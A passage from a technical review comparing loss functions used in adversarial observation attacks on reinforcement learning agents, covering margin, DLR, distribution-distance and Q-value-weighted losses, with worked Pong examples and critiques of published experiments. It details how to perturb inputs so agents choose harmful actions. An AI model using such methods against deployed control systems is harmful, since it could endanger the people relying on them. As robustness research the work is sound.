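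With three actions, the result is reversed. The margin loss again depends on B, so its attack brightens the pixel, but B is barely sensitive to the change and rises only to 2.53. Cross-entropy also depends on C, which starts further behind but is fifty times as sensitive as B. Its attack darkens the pixel by 0.3, which raises C to 3.5, and the agent switches to C.

The failure in this case comes from the search, because the margin is highest, at 0.5, when the pixel is darkest. In general, if any change within the budget flips the action, the change with the highest margin also flips it. Maximizing cross-entropy doesn't guarantee this, as the four-action case shows. But gradient methods don't always find the change with the highest margin. Here, PGD started from the original frame would change the pixel in the wrong direction, as FGSM does. PGD started from a random point within the budget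 would succeed about a third of the time.

Neither loss is therefore always better. If action scores change linearly with the perturbation, the easiest rival action to promote is the one with the smallest gap relative to its slope, which may not be the second-best action. Lin and colleagues describe an image attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and others that uses this idea. It estimates where the boundaries between labels lie and repeatedly moves the image towards the closest one. An attacker can also run a separate search for each rival action, which means 17 searches per frame in a game with 18 actions.

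### Dividing out the scale

The size of the margin depends on the units of the reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 100, a lead of 0.5 becomes a lead of 50, although the agent's choices are the same. Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, to remove this dependence. With Q-values in place of logits, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{M}{Q_{(1)}-Q_{(3)}}$$

where $Q_{(1)}$ and $Q_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest Q-values on the altered frames. Adding a constant to every Q-value leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying every Q-value by a positive constant changes the top and bottom equally. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the preferred action leads, and is positive once a rival overtakes it. In the four-action case it starts at −0.5/0.6, or −0.83.

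The rescaling alone doesn't change the FGSM perturbation, because multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't change the signs of its gradient. Scale does matter when an attacker has to balance the loss against another term, which Carlini and Wagner's formula does with the constant $c$.

The denominator has a second effect because it varies with the pixels. An attacker can raise the ratio either by closing the gap between the top two actions or by pushing the third one down. Croce and Hein intended this, reasoning that it favours inputs where the top two scores are close together and the third is well behind. But the ratio can also rise without the attack getting any closer to changing the action. With Q-values of 3, 2.5 and 2.4, lowering the last to 1 raises the ratio from −0.83 to −0.25, while the second-best action still trails by 0.5. In the three-action case above, the ratio leads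 FGSM to brighten the pixel, which pushes down C, the only action that could have overtaken A within the budget.

The loss needs at least three actions, and it becomes unstable if three interchangeable actions share the top value because the denominator is then close to 0.

### When the attacker wants a particular action

To push the agent towards a chosen action $t$, the attacker can maximise a targeted margin:

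$$M_t=Q_t-\max_{b\neq t}Q_b$$

The targeted margin is positive exactly when the agent takes the target action $t$. A positive targeted margin is harder to achieve than a positive untargeted one, because $t$ has to beat every other action, and the strongest of these can change during the search. Suppose that two other actions have values of 2.0 and 1.9, and that brightening a pixel lowers the first and raises the second by the same amount. One step changes the values to 1.9 and 2.0. The next step then darkens the pixel to lower the second value, which returns the pixel to its original brightness.

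Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) suspected this kind of cancellation in *Square Attack*, a black-box method for image classifiers that alters a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change only if the loss improves. The margin worked well for untargeted attacks, but a targeted margin used more queries than necessary. They hypothesized that different labels become the strongest rival at different iterations, so the changes tend to cancel. They noticed the effect particularly on ImageNet, which has very many labels, and switched to cross-entropy on the target label, which accounts for every rival's score at once. In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026) also use a margin for untargeted attacks on images and cross-entropy for targeted ones. An Atari agent has at most 18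 actions, so the cancellation is probably milder there.

The targeted version of DLR avoids the switching by comparing $t$ only with the original label. A positive value means that the original label no longer has the highest score, but the label that does may not be $t$. Croce and Hein also replace the third-highest score in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth, because a target in third place would otherwise give a constant loss of −1. This version needs at least four actions, so it cannot be used on Freeway, where the agent has three.

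### Stopping once the action flips

Perturbing an observation more than is needed to change the agent's action is wasteful if every perturbation counts against a shared budget. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) designed an attack around this in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, to test a defence that adds random noise to the agent's observations. The attacker has one $\ell_2$ budget $B$ for the whole game, so the squared sizes of all the perturbations may add up to at most $B^2$. With $B=1$, the attacker can make two perturbations of size 0.6 or eleven of size 0.3.

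Against a DQN, the attack does the following at each step:

1. Compute the Q-values on the true frames and list every action that trails the best by at least a threshold $\lambda_Q$.
2. For each listed action, take small gradient steps that raise its softmax probability, and stop as soon as the agent would choose it.
3. Of the actions reached within the remaining budget, induce the one with the lowest true Q-value.
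4. If there is none, leave the frame alone and save the budget.

The gradient steps use cross-entropy on the target, but the stopping rule is the same as checking whether the targeted margin has turned positive. The threshold excludes actions that are nearly as good as the best. Kumar and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on a version of Pong that ends after one point. In the invented Pong example, even the lowest threshold would rule out an attack while the ball is far away, because the worst action is only 0.02 worse than the best. It would allow an attack when the ball is about to arrive.

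The attack was effective against undefended agents but much weaker against agents that add noise to their observations. One reason, Kumar and colleagues suggest, is that the target action may rank first on average over many random draws of the noise but not on the draw the agent gets. A change that stops right at the decision boundary leaves little room for such variation.

### Rivals that make no difference

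A positive margin guarantees that the agent chooses a different action, but not that its score falls. Qu and colleagues assume that deviating from the preferred action always makes the rest of the game worse, which is true only if that action was the single best one. Because the margin loss considers only the second-best action, it favours mild or harmless errors even more strongly than cross-entropy does. In the earlier Pong example with duplicate actions, it would put all of its weight on the second "up", where cross-entropy puts half.

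Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) met a similar problem outside games. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they attacked agents that charge and discharge a building's battery. Untargeted attacks changed the action at nearly every step but had relatively little effect on power consumption, because the agent often moved only to a slightly different charging rate. Their solution was to restrict the margin to a group $G$ of actions that differ enough to matter:

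$$M_G=\max_{b\in G}Q_b-Q_{a^*}$$

If the agent would otherwise charge the battery, $G$ contains all the discharging actions, and the attack succeeds if any of them scores highest. A layer added to the attacker's copy of the network lets existing software run this attack. The layer outputs only two numbers, the highest charging score and the highest discharging score, and an ordinary margin attack on them pushes the agent toward discharging.

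Broda-Milian and colleagues report that adding this layer more than doubled the effect of the untargeted attack on an agent that sets a continuous charging rate, with similarly sized changes to the observations. For comparison, they trained a second agent to pick the most harmful action at each step and aimed the attack at that action. This targeted attack more than tripled power consumption but visibly distorted the observations. In Pong, the equivalent of their group would be every action that doesn't move the paddle in the preferred direction.

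### Evidence on which loss works better

No published experiment appears to replace cross-entropy with a margin loss on a reinforcement learning agent while keeping everything else the same. Standen and colleagues compare cross-entropy with two losses that account for how bad each action is, but not with a margin loss. *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that learn a model of their visual surroundings, compares its method with five others, none based on a margin loss.

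The closest comparison on Atari is in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which scores attacks on a combination of effectiveness and stealth. When each method attacked every frame, the Carlini–Wagner attack scored lower than FGSM and PGD in all five games. The difference was largest in Pong, at 0.04 against 0.77 and 0.81, and smaller in Pacman, at 0.56 against 0.64 and 0.67. The paper attributes this partly to how little the Carlini–Wagner attack changes the frame. Because the attacks differ in their search method and in how much they alter the frame, the result is only weak evidence about the margin loss itself.

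Comparisons are cleaner on image classifiers. The margin far outperformed cross-entropy on the saturated classifier that Croce and Hein tested. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller difference on classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a ballot is blank or filled. With a budget large enough to turn any pixel black or white, cross-entropy left one classifier with 1.7 per cent accuracy even after extensive tuning, while a plain margin reduced accuracy to 0. With only two labels, the losses have parallel gradients, so the attacks could differ only because of rounding or different settings.

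Neither result applies directly to Atari, where saturation is less likely at $T=1$. If the choice of loss matters there, it should matter most in games like Seaquest, which have many actions with similar values, because the cross-entropy gradient then weights all the competing actions almost equally, while the margin loss includes only one of them.

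## Losses that measure the distance between action distributions

A distance loss compares the probabilities of all actions, whereas cross-entropy and margin losses focus on the preferred action. If $p_a$ is the probability of action $a$ on the original frames and $q_a$ is its probability on the altered frames, the attacker searches for the change to the frames that moves $q$ as far as possible from $p$.

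Zhang and colleagues proposed such a loss because this search doesn't need Q-values. PPO and similar algorithms learn how good each state is but not how good each action is. Even when an agent has Q-values, poor estimates can send an attack in the wrong direction.

### Two distances and a worked example

The maximal action difference attack of Zhang and colleagues, or MAD, maximises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

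$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p_a\ln\frac{p_a}{q_a}$$

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, maximise the Bhattacharyya distance instead, and call their attack distribution-aware PGD, or DAPGD:

$$D_{\mathrm{B}}(p,q)=-\ln\sum_a\sqrt{p_a q_a}$$

Both are 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The sum inside the Bhattacharyya distance measures overlap, from 0 for distributions with no action in common to 1 for identical distributions.

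Suppose that a policy network playing Pong gives "up" a probability of 0.70, "stay" 0.20 and "down" 0.10, and that an attack moves 0.30 from "up" to "stay". The two distances are then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=0.70\ln\tfrac{0.70}{0.40}+0.20\ln\tfrac{0.20}{0.50}+0.10\ln 1\approx0.39-0.18+0=0.21$$

$$D_{\mathrm{B}}=-\ln(0.5292+0.3162+0.1000)\approx0.056$$

The table compares this attack, A, with another possible attack, B. The last column gives the average of the earlier Pong values for a ball about to arrive (0.90, −0.20 and −0.95), weighted by the probabilities in each row.

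| | Up | Stay | Down | KL | Bhattacharyya | Cross-entropy | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Attack A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.056 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Attack B | 0.78 | 0.219 | 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.043 | 0.25 | 0.66 |

KL ranks B above A, although B makes the agent play better. B nearly eliminates "down", and KL grows without limit as the probability of any action that the agent sometimes takes approaches 0. The Bhattacharyya distance is less sensitive to probabilities near 0. Removing "down" completely and dividing its probability proportionally between the other two actions would make KL infinite, but the Bhattacharyya distance would be only 0.053.

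The two losses differ only when the probabilities change a lot. If each probability changes by a small amount $d_a$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\frac12\sum_a\frac{d_a^2}{p_a},\qquad D_{\mathrm{B}}\approx\frac18\sum_a\frac{d_a^2}{p_a}$$

With a small perturbation budget, the KL divergence is about four times the Bhattacharyya distance, and their gradients point in nearly the same direction. FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient, so the choice between the two losses should hardly matter.

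### Does the attack apply to discrete actions?

An agent that controls a robot or a car often outputs a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle. If the attack moves the mean from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ and leaves the spread $\sigma$ unchanged, the distances are

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{(\mu-\mu')^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad D_{\mathrm{B}}=\frac{(\mu-\mu')^2}{8\sigma^2}$$

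If a Gaussian policy has a fixed standard deviation of 0.5, moving its mean action from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a KL divergence of 0.18 and a Bhattacharyya distance of 0.045. Both increase with the size of the shift, so maximising either one pushes the mean action as far as possible from its original value.

Papers disagree about whether MAD also applies to agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. Zhang and colleagues proposed it for continuous actions and attacked their DQNs with cross-entropy. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MAD as maximising the distance between the normal action and the action under attack. Such a distance can be measured between steering angles, but not between labels such as "up" and "fire". *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) and *CIVA* run MAD against Atari agents by maximising the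 KL divergence between the agent's normal action probabilities and its probabilities under attack.

The disagreement comes from two definitions of the attack, one measuring the distance between actions and the other between distributions. The two are equivalent for a Gaussian with a fixed spread. For discrete actions, only the distance between distributions makes sense, and it requires an agent that outputs probabilities. Zhang and colleagues measure this distance with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. They note that the distance between a DQN's behaviour before and after an attack is either 0 or 1, because a DQN puts all its probability on one action. As with cross-entropy, the attacker has to apply a softmax to the Q-values, and then measures a distribution that the DQN doesn't use to act.

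### Why the search needs a random start

With no change to the frames, $q$ equals $p$ and the distance is 0, the lowest value it can have. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at its minimum. For the two losses this follows directly from their formulas:

$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}=-\sum_a\frac{p_a}{q_a}\nabla q_a,\qquad \nabla D_{\mathrm{B}}=-\frac{1}{2\sum_b\sqrt{p_bq_b}}\sum_a\sqrt{\frac{p_a}{q_a}}\,\nabla q_a$$

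At $q=p$ every ratio is 1, and both gradients become multiples of $\sum_a\nabla q_a$. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. FGSM therefore leaves the frame unchanged, and PGD started from the original frame never moves. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, because its gradient there includes only the preferred action's term.

A random start gets the search moving, but it may also determine where the search ends. For example, an agent might have two actions and choose its preferred one with probability 0.70. One pixel controls the difference between the two softmax inputs, and the budget lets the attacker change this difference by up to 1 in either direction. Darkening the pixel fully lowers the preferred action's probability to 0.46, with a KL divergence of 0.116. Brightening it fully raises the probability to 0.86, with a KL divergence of 0.090. The distance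 increases steadily in both directions, so PGD continues in the direction of the random start. Half of the starts therefore make the agent more likely to take its preferred action. Running the search several times and keeping the result with the largest distance solves the problem in this case, but takes several times as much computation.

Zhang and colleagues add fresh random noise to the gradient at every step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. At the first step the gradient is zero, so the noise alone determines which way each input moves. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses the same method but stops early once neither the observation nor the Q-value of the resulting action changes much between steps.

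DAPGD adds noise only once, before the first step, with a typical size of 0.001 per input against a budget of 0.1. Each step then moves every input by 2/255, so an input that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit in 13 steps. The published algorithm limits the change to the budget and then adds it to the already altered observation, which would count the change twice. This looks like a misprint, and adding the change to the original observation instead would correct it.

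*CIVA* includes both MAD and DAPGD among its baselines, and its listings start both attacks from an unchanged frame. If the gradient there were exactly zero, neither attack would change the frame. But in the paper's results, the changes made by both attacks vary from frame to frame, so the searches did move. The code, which the paper promises but doesn't link to, may add a random start that the text and listings omit. Rounding errors could also have started the search, because PGD turns even a gradient of $10^{-9}$ into a full-sized step.

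DAPGD did little damage to the Pong agent in *CIVA*, but we can't tell whether the loss or the implementation was responsible without knowing how the search started. MAD did far more damage with the same listed start, so the start alone probably doesn't explain DAPGD's weak result.

### Agents that sample and agents that don't

A distance loss is most informative when an agent samples its actions and more than one of them is good. For example, a driving agent approaching an obstacle might swerve left with a probability of 0.40, swerve right with 0.35 and drive straight on with 0.25. An attack that moves 0.30 of probability from "right" to "straight on" raises the chance of a crash from 25 to 55 per cent. Cross-entropy stays the same because the probability of "left" hasn't changed. The KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.48 and the Bhattacharyya distance from 0 to 0.10.

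For a DQN, the same sensitivity can be a drawback. Attack B in the Pong table has the larger KL divergence, but "up" still ranks first, so a DQN with those softmax probabilities would still choose it. A distance loss can use the whole budget to rearrange the lower-ranked actions or increase the preferred action's lead. A high cross-entropy at least means that the preferred action has become less likely.

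Zhang and colleagues justify MAD with a theorem that limits how much reward an attack can cost. The largest fall in expected return, from any starting state, is at most

$$2\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)R_{\max}\times D_{\max}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value and $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation distance that the attacker can cause in any state. A small distance everywhere therefore guarantees a small loss of reward, which is a good reason to train agents to keep the distance small. The theorem doesn't show that a large distance causes a large loss, which is what an attacker would need.

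The limit is also very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, it is 19,802 times the distance. Returns in such a game lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200. The theorem is therefore informative only if the attacker can't shift more than about 1 per cent of the probability in any state.

Zhang and colleagues tested MAD on PPO agents that control simulated walking robots. The table gives average rewards over 50 runs. The last column gives the rewards under an attack that uses a separately trained estimate of action values.

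| Robot | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Attack using action values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

On Humanoid, MAD did nearly as much damage as the attack that used action values. On Walker2d, it did no more damage than random noise, although the action-value attack easily disrupted the agent within the same budget. *CIVA* also found that an agent can lose little reward even when its action distribution shifts a lot.

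Sun and colleagues compared the KL attack with one that lowers the preferred action's probability, testing both on seven DQN agents and six policy networks trained with A2C. The KL attack did less damage to all seven DQN agents and five of the six policy networks. With a budget of 0.0002, the DQN agent on Pong averaged a score of 15 under the KL attack and −10 under the other. The policy networks output real action probabilities, but that wasn't enough to give the KL attack an advantage against them.

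The exception was the A2C agent on Seaquest, which scored 46 under the KL attack and 356 under the other. That test had a budget of 0.005, the largest in the 13 tests. The larger budget might explain the result if small budgets keep the search close to its starting point, where the distance is nearly the same for helpful and harmful changes. But a single exception is weak evidence for this.

Sun and colleagues also proved that at least one of the most harmful attacks always pushes the action probabilities as far as the budget allows in some direction. An attack that maximizes a distance loss also pushes them far, but in the direction that gives the greatest distance, which may not be the most harmful one.

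### The 2025 navigation experiments

Duan and colleagues designed DAPGD to fix a weakness of ordinary PGD against agents that sample continuous actions. In their account, PGD draws one action from the original distribution and one from the altered distribution, then takes a step to increase the squared difference between them. Much of that difference is due to chance. If each distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, two draws typically differ by about 0.7 even when the distributions are identical. The direction of the next step then depends largely on which draw was higher, so successive steps may cancel out. DAPGD avoids this noise by comparing the distributions directly.

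They compared DAPGD with seven other attacks on three simulated driving tasks, in which a car has to reach a goal, follow a circle or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The agent sets the car's speed and steering from lidar and other sensor readings. They trained the agents with TRPO for 10 million steps, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The iterative attacks ran for 50 or 100 steps, and the table reports whichever did more damage. Each result is an average over 1,000 episodes in three independent experiments.

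| Task | No attack | PGD | Strongest other attack | DAPGD | Extra reduction from DAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 23.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 | 6.5% |
| Circle | 42.1 | 40.9 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 4.8% |
| Button | 9.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 44.7% |

The last column compares the fall in reward under DAPGD with the fall under the strongest other attack. It averages 18.67 per cent, the figure Duan and colleagues report, and most of that comes from the button task. On the goal task, the difference between the two attacks is smaller than the reported spread of either result.

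TPGD was the strongest of the other attacks in all three tasks. In image classification, TPGD usually means a version of PGD that maximises a KL divergence. If it means the same here, most of the improvement over ordinary PGD comes from comparing distributions, and the Bhattacharyya distance adds little on two of the three tasks.

Duan and colleagues then trained the agents for another 5 million steps under PGD attacks and repeated the test. They report an average advantage of 25.38 per cent over the best other attack. That figure matches their results if one measures each drop in reward from the agent's score under the 50-step PGD attack used in training, rather than from its score without an attack. The advantage was 1.2 points of reward on the goal task, 0.1 on the circle task and 0.3 on the button task.

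Another comparison on the button task replaced the Bhattacharyya distance with KL divergence and two other measures. The Bhattacharyya version gave the lowest reward at every number of steps. Its advantage over KL can be real only if the spread of the agents' Gaussian action distributions varies with the observation. If the spread is fixed, as is common with TRPO, the Bhattacharyya distance is exactly a quarter of the KL divergence, and PGD takes the same steps with either. Any difference between the two would then have to come from the random starts, rounding or chance events in the simulation.

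Duan and colleagues write that the loss also works with discrete actions, but they tested it only with continuous ones. Their results therefore can't show whether the Bhattacharyya distance would do better than KL or cross-entropy against an Atari agent.

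## Losses that weigh how bad the induced action is

In the invented Pong example, going down instead of up loses the agent 0.02 points when the ball is far away and 1.85 when it is about to arrive. None of the loss functions covered so far accounts for how many points a mistake loses. A DQN's Q-values estimate this, and a white-box attacker can read them from the network. With three loss functions, the attacker uses these estimates to choose which mistake to cause.

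### Three formulas

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the worst-action loss. The attacker looks up the action $w$ with the lowest Q-value on the true frames, then searches for altered frames that make this action as likely as possible:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \log p_w(s+\delta),\qquad w=\arg\min_a Q(s,a)$$

As before, $p_a(s+\delta)$ is the softmax probability of action $a$ on the altered frames.

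The expected-value loss takes every action into account. It averages the true-frame Q-values, weighting each by the action's probability on the altered frames:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_a p_a(s+\delta)\,Q(s,a)$$

This attack is the discrete counterpart of one that Zhang and colleagues describe for agents with continuous actions, such as steering angles. In their version, the attacker minimises $Q(s,\pi(s+\delta))$, the value in the true state $s$ of the action the agent chooses when it sees the altered observation $s+\delta$.

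Standen and colleagues proposed a weighted loss as a compromise between harm and ease. Write $D_a=Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a)$ for the cost of taking action $a$ instead of the preferred action $a^*$. The attacker then raises the log-probability of every action in proportion to its cost:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \frac{\sum_a D_a\log p_a(s+\delta)}{\sum_a D_a}$$

They also test what they call the maximum loss, which is the worst-action loss under another name.

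Two of the published formulas contain misprints. The target distribution of Pattanaik and colleagues gives probability 1 "if $a_w=1$", but it should give probability 1 to the action $a_w$. In the maximum loss of Standen and colleagues, the numerator of the softmax contains the largest cost instead of the Q-value of the action with that cost. With Q-values of 1 and −1, the printed fraction is 2.4, which can't be a probability.

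The published weighted formula also doesn't specify which frames to use when computing the costs. They must be computed on the true frames, because if PGD recomputed them on the altered frames, a harmful action would lose all its weight as soon as it ranked first, and the next step could push the agent away from it again.

### An example with three actions

Take a frame with two pixels and three actions, A, B and C, whose Q-values respond to the pixels in straight lines:

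| Action | Q-value on the true frame | Change per unit of pixel 1 | Change per unit of pixel 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2.8 | +1 | +1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.0 | −3 | +3 | 3.0 |

The softmax probabilities at $T=1$ are 0.535, 0.438 and 0.027. As for cross-entropy, the attacker's direction for each loss is a weighted sum of the terms $\nabla Q_b-\nabla Q_{a^*}$, one for each rival action $b$, and only the weights differ between losses. In the table, $V=2.83$ is the expected value before the attack.

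| Loss | Weight of rival $b$ | B | C | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $p_b$ | 0.438 | 0.027 | + | + |
| Margin | 1 for the runner-up, 0 for the rest | 1 | 0 | + | + |
| Worst-action | $1-p_b$ for the worst action, $-p_b$ for the rest | −0.438 | 0.973 | − | + |
| Expected-value | $p_b\,(V-Q(s,b))$ | 0.014 | 0.075 | − | + |
| Weighted | $D_b/\sum_a D_a-p_b$ | −0.376 | 0.911 | − | + |

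For pixel 1 under the worst-action loss, the sum is $-0.438\times1+0.973\times(-3)$, or −3.36, so FGSM darkens that pixel. For pixel 2 it is $-0.438\times1+0.973\times3$, or 2.48, so FGSM brightens it. Cross-entropy and the margin brighten both pixels. The results depend on the budget:

| Losses | Budget | Q(A) | Q(B) | Q(C) | Action taken | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, margin | 0.25 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | B | 0.2 |
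| The three that use costs | 0.25 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 | A | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, margin | 0.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | B | 0.2 |
| The three that use costs | 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 | C | 3.0 |

Brightening both pixels induces B at any budget above 0.1, but a larger budget does no further damage. Darkening pixel 1 and brightening pixel 2 does no damage unless the budget exceeds 0.5, but then does fifteen times as much as brightening both.

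These results are for a DQN. A policy network that samples its actions with the same probabilities would already lose value at 0.25, because the probability of C rises from 0.027 to 0.109. Its expected value falls from 2.83 to 2.59. Brightening both pixels lowers it only to 2.825.

The expected-value loss is also sensitive to temperature. Its weights include the factor $p_b$, so like cross-entropy it gives little weight to actions that are currently unlikely, even very bad ones. At $T=0.5$ the probability of C drops to 0.0015, B's weight rises to 0.046 and C's falls to 0.004. The attack then brightens both pixels and induces B. The directions of the worst-action and weighted losses don't change.

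### Why the values must come from the true state

The environment responds to the action in the true state, so the loss must evaluate the action in that state too. An attacker who instead minimised $\sum_a p_a(s+\delta)\,Q(s+\delta,a)$ would be searching for frames to which the network assigns a low value. In the example, the gradient of that sum is about (0.57, 0.28), so the attacker would darken both pixels. B's value falls and C's stays at 0, and the agent still takes A at every budget, even though the network's estimate of its prospects has dropped.

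Zhang and colleagues found an error in the continuous-action attack of Pattanaik and colleagues, which follows the gradient of $Q(s+\delta,\pi(s+\delta))$. Here $Q$ is a critic, a network that estimates values and that some algorithms train alongside the policy $\pi$. One part of the gradient captures how the observation changes the action, and the other captures how the observation directly changes the critic's value estimate. Only the first part matters to the attacker. Zhang and colleagues removed the second by holding the state inside $Q$ fixed at its true value, and report that the corrected attack works better.

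PPO's critic doesn't estimate action values, so this correction can't be used with it. When Zhang and colleagues attacked PPO agents by searching for observations with a low state value, a simulated Humanoid robot scored 5,495, slightly more than the 5,271 it scored without an attack.

### The argument of Pattanaik and colleagues

Pattanaik and colleagues object to the cross-entropy attack of Huang and colleagues because making the best action less likely doesn't necessarily make the worst one more likely. In the example, brightening both pixels by 0.25 lowers the probability of A from 0.54 to 0.42, but also lowers the probability of C from 0.027 to 0.021.

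They also prove that their loss gives an "optimal" attack. The proof depends on defining an attack as any change that makes the worst action more likely. The loss is the logarithm of that action's probability, so maximising the loss also maximises the probability. Under this definition, the change that failed at a budget of 0.25 counts as an attack, but the one that switched the agent to B doesn't. The theorem doesn't show that this loss lowers the score more than other losses do.

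The experiments used a double DQN, a variant of DQN that overestimates Q-values less, on two small control tasks. In cart-pole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in mountain car it drives an underpowered car up a hill. The main attack computes the gradient of the worst-action loss once, then tries several random distances along it, each giving a candidate perturbed observation. For each candidate, the attack finds the action the agent would take and looks up that action's value in the true state. It keeps the candidate with the lowest value.

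This did more damage than adding random noise and using the same check to choose among the samples. Random noise with the check did more damage than either the attack of Huang and colleagues or repeated gradient steps on the worst-action loss without the check. The check therefore seems to matter at least as much as the loss. For a DQN, it measures the true-state value of the action that the agent will take, which is what the attacker wants to know.

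Cart-pole gives a further reason to doubt that the loss explains the results. The agent can only push the cart left or right, so the action that isn't the best is the worst. Cross-entropy and the worst-action loss therefore have parallel gradients.

### When the Q-values are wrong

A loss that weighs how bad the induced action is relies on the agent's value estimates for actions it hardly ever takes. Training pushes a DQN to estimate its best action's value accurately, because it acts on that estimate, but an error in the value of a clearly inferior action rarely changes its play. An attacker who trusts such a value may therefore target an action that does little harm.

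One solution is for the attacker to train a new critic. Zhang and colleagues do this in their Robust Sarsa attack, named after Sarsa, an algorithm that learns the value of actions under the policy the agent really follows. The attacker records the agent playing. Each record contains a state $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$, the next state $s'$ and the next action $a'$. The new critic minimises

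$$\sum\big[r+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]^2+\lambda\sum\max_{\hat a\text{ near }a}\big[Q(s,\hat a)-Q(s,a)\big]^2$$

The first sum makes each value consistent with the reward and the value that followed it. The second penalises the critic if a slightly different action receives a very different value. Without that penalty, the critic's value might drop steeply for a tiny change in a motor force, and the attack would follow a slope that doesn't exist in the environment. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ and kept the one that produced the most damaging attack.

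The robots in the table are the PPO agents from the previous section, where Robust Sarsa was the attack that used action values. Scores are averages over 50 runs.

| Robot | No attack | Low state value, original critic | New critic, no penalty | New critic with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 1,799 | 2,757 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,589 | 2,225 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,495 | 716 | 1,036 |

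Retraining alone made the attack stronger on two robots and weaker on Hopper. The penalty helped a lot on Hopper and Walker2d but not on Humanoid. The Hopper comparison may not be quite fair, because Zhang and colleagues give its budget as 0.075 in one place and 0.05 in another.

They also combined Robust Sarsa with MAD, the attack that maximises the KL divergence between action distributions. The attacker minimises a weighted sum of the critic's value and the negative divergence, with weights chosen to roughly balance the two terms. The combination lowered the Humanoid score further, to 884, but made little difference on the other two robots.

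Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Policy*, attacked agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data, using either the agent's own critic or a new one that the attacker trained on 10,000 steps of the agent's play. Across three simulated robots, attacks with the agent's own critic cut the score of one algorithm, TD3+BC, by 57 per cent, and those with the new critic cut it by 63 per cent.

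The difference between the two critics varied widely across algorithms. On the walking robot, attacks using the new critic cut the score of an agent trained with conservative Q-learning from 55.8 to 13.8, while attacks using the agent's own critic cut it only to 36.7. Conservative Q-learning deliberately lowers the values of actions missing from its data, which may make its critic a poor measure of how harmful an action really is. For TD3+BC on the same robot, attacks using the new critic were slightly less effective than those using the agent's own, leaving a score of 48.2 rather than 43.7.

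Neither experiment involved discrete actions, and the method would need changes for an Atari agent. The penalty compares neighbouring actions, and discrete actions such as "fire" have no neighbours. Also, a DQN that always takes its top-ranked action generates no data on what happens after other actions, so a critic trained only on its ordinary play would have to estimate the values the attacker needs most without that data. The attacker could collect it by first forcing the agent into some random mistakes.

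### When the worst action is out of reach

The worst-action loss targets a single action, so the attack may leave the agent's play unchanged if the budget is too small to induce that action. In the example, more PGD steps don't help at a budget of 0.25, because no change within the budget raises C above 1.5. This may partly explain why the worst-action loss did less damage than untargeted cross-entropy on six of the seven Atari DQNs that Sun and colleagues attacked with very small budgets.

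Checking the result before using it, as Pattanaik and colleagues do, helps only if one of the candidates induces a different harmful action. In the example, B does not overtake A anywhere along the worst-action gradient. Random noise is more useful. If each pixel changes by a random amount between −0.25 and 0.25, B ranks first in 18 per cent of draws, so at least one of ten draws would put B first 86 per cent of the time. An attacker can also run an untargeted search alongside the worst-action one and keep whichever result harms the agent more.

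The weighted loss can avoid the problem when several actions are nearly as bad as the worst one. The following frame has a single pixel and a budget of 0.55:

| Action | Q-value | Change per unit of brightness | Cost | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | +5 | 2.5 | 0.31 |
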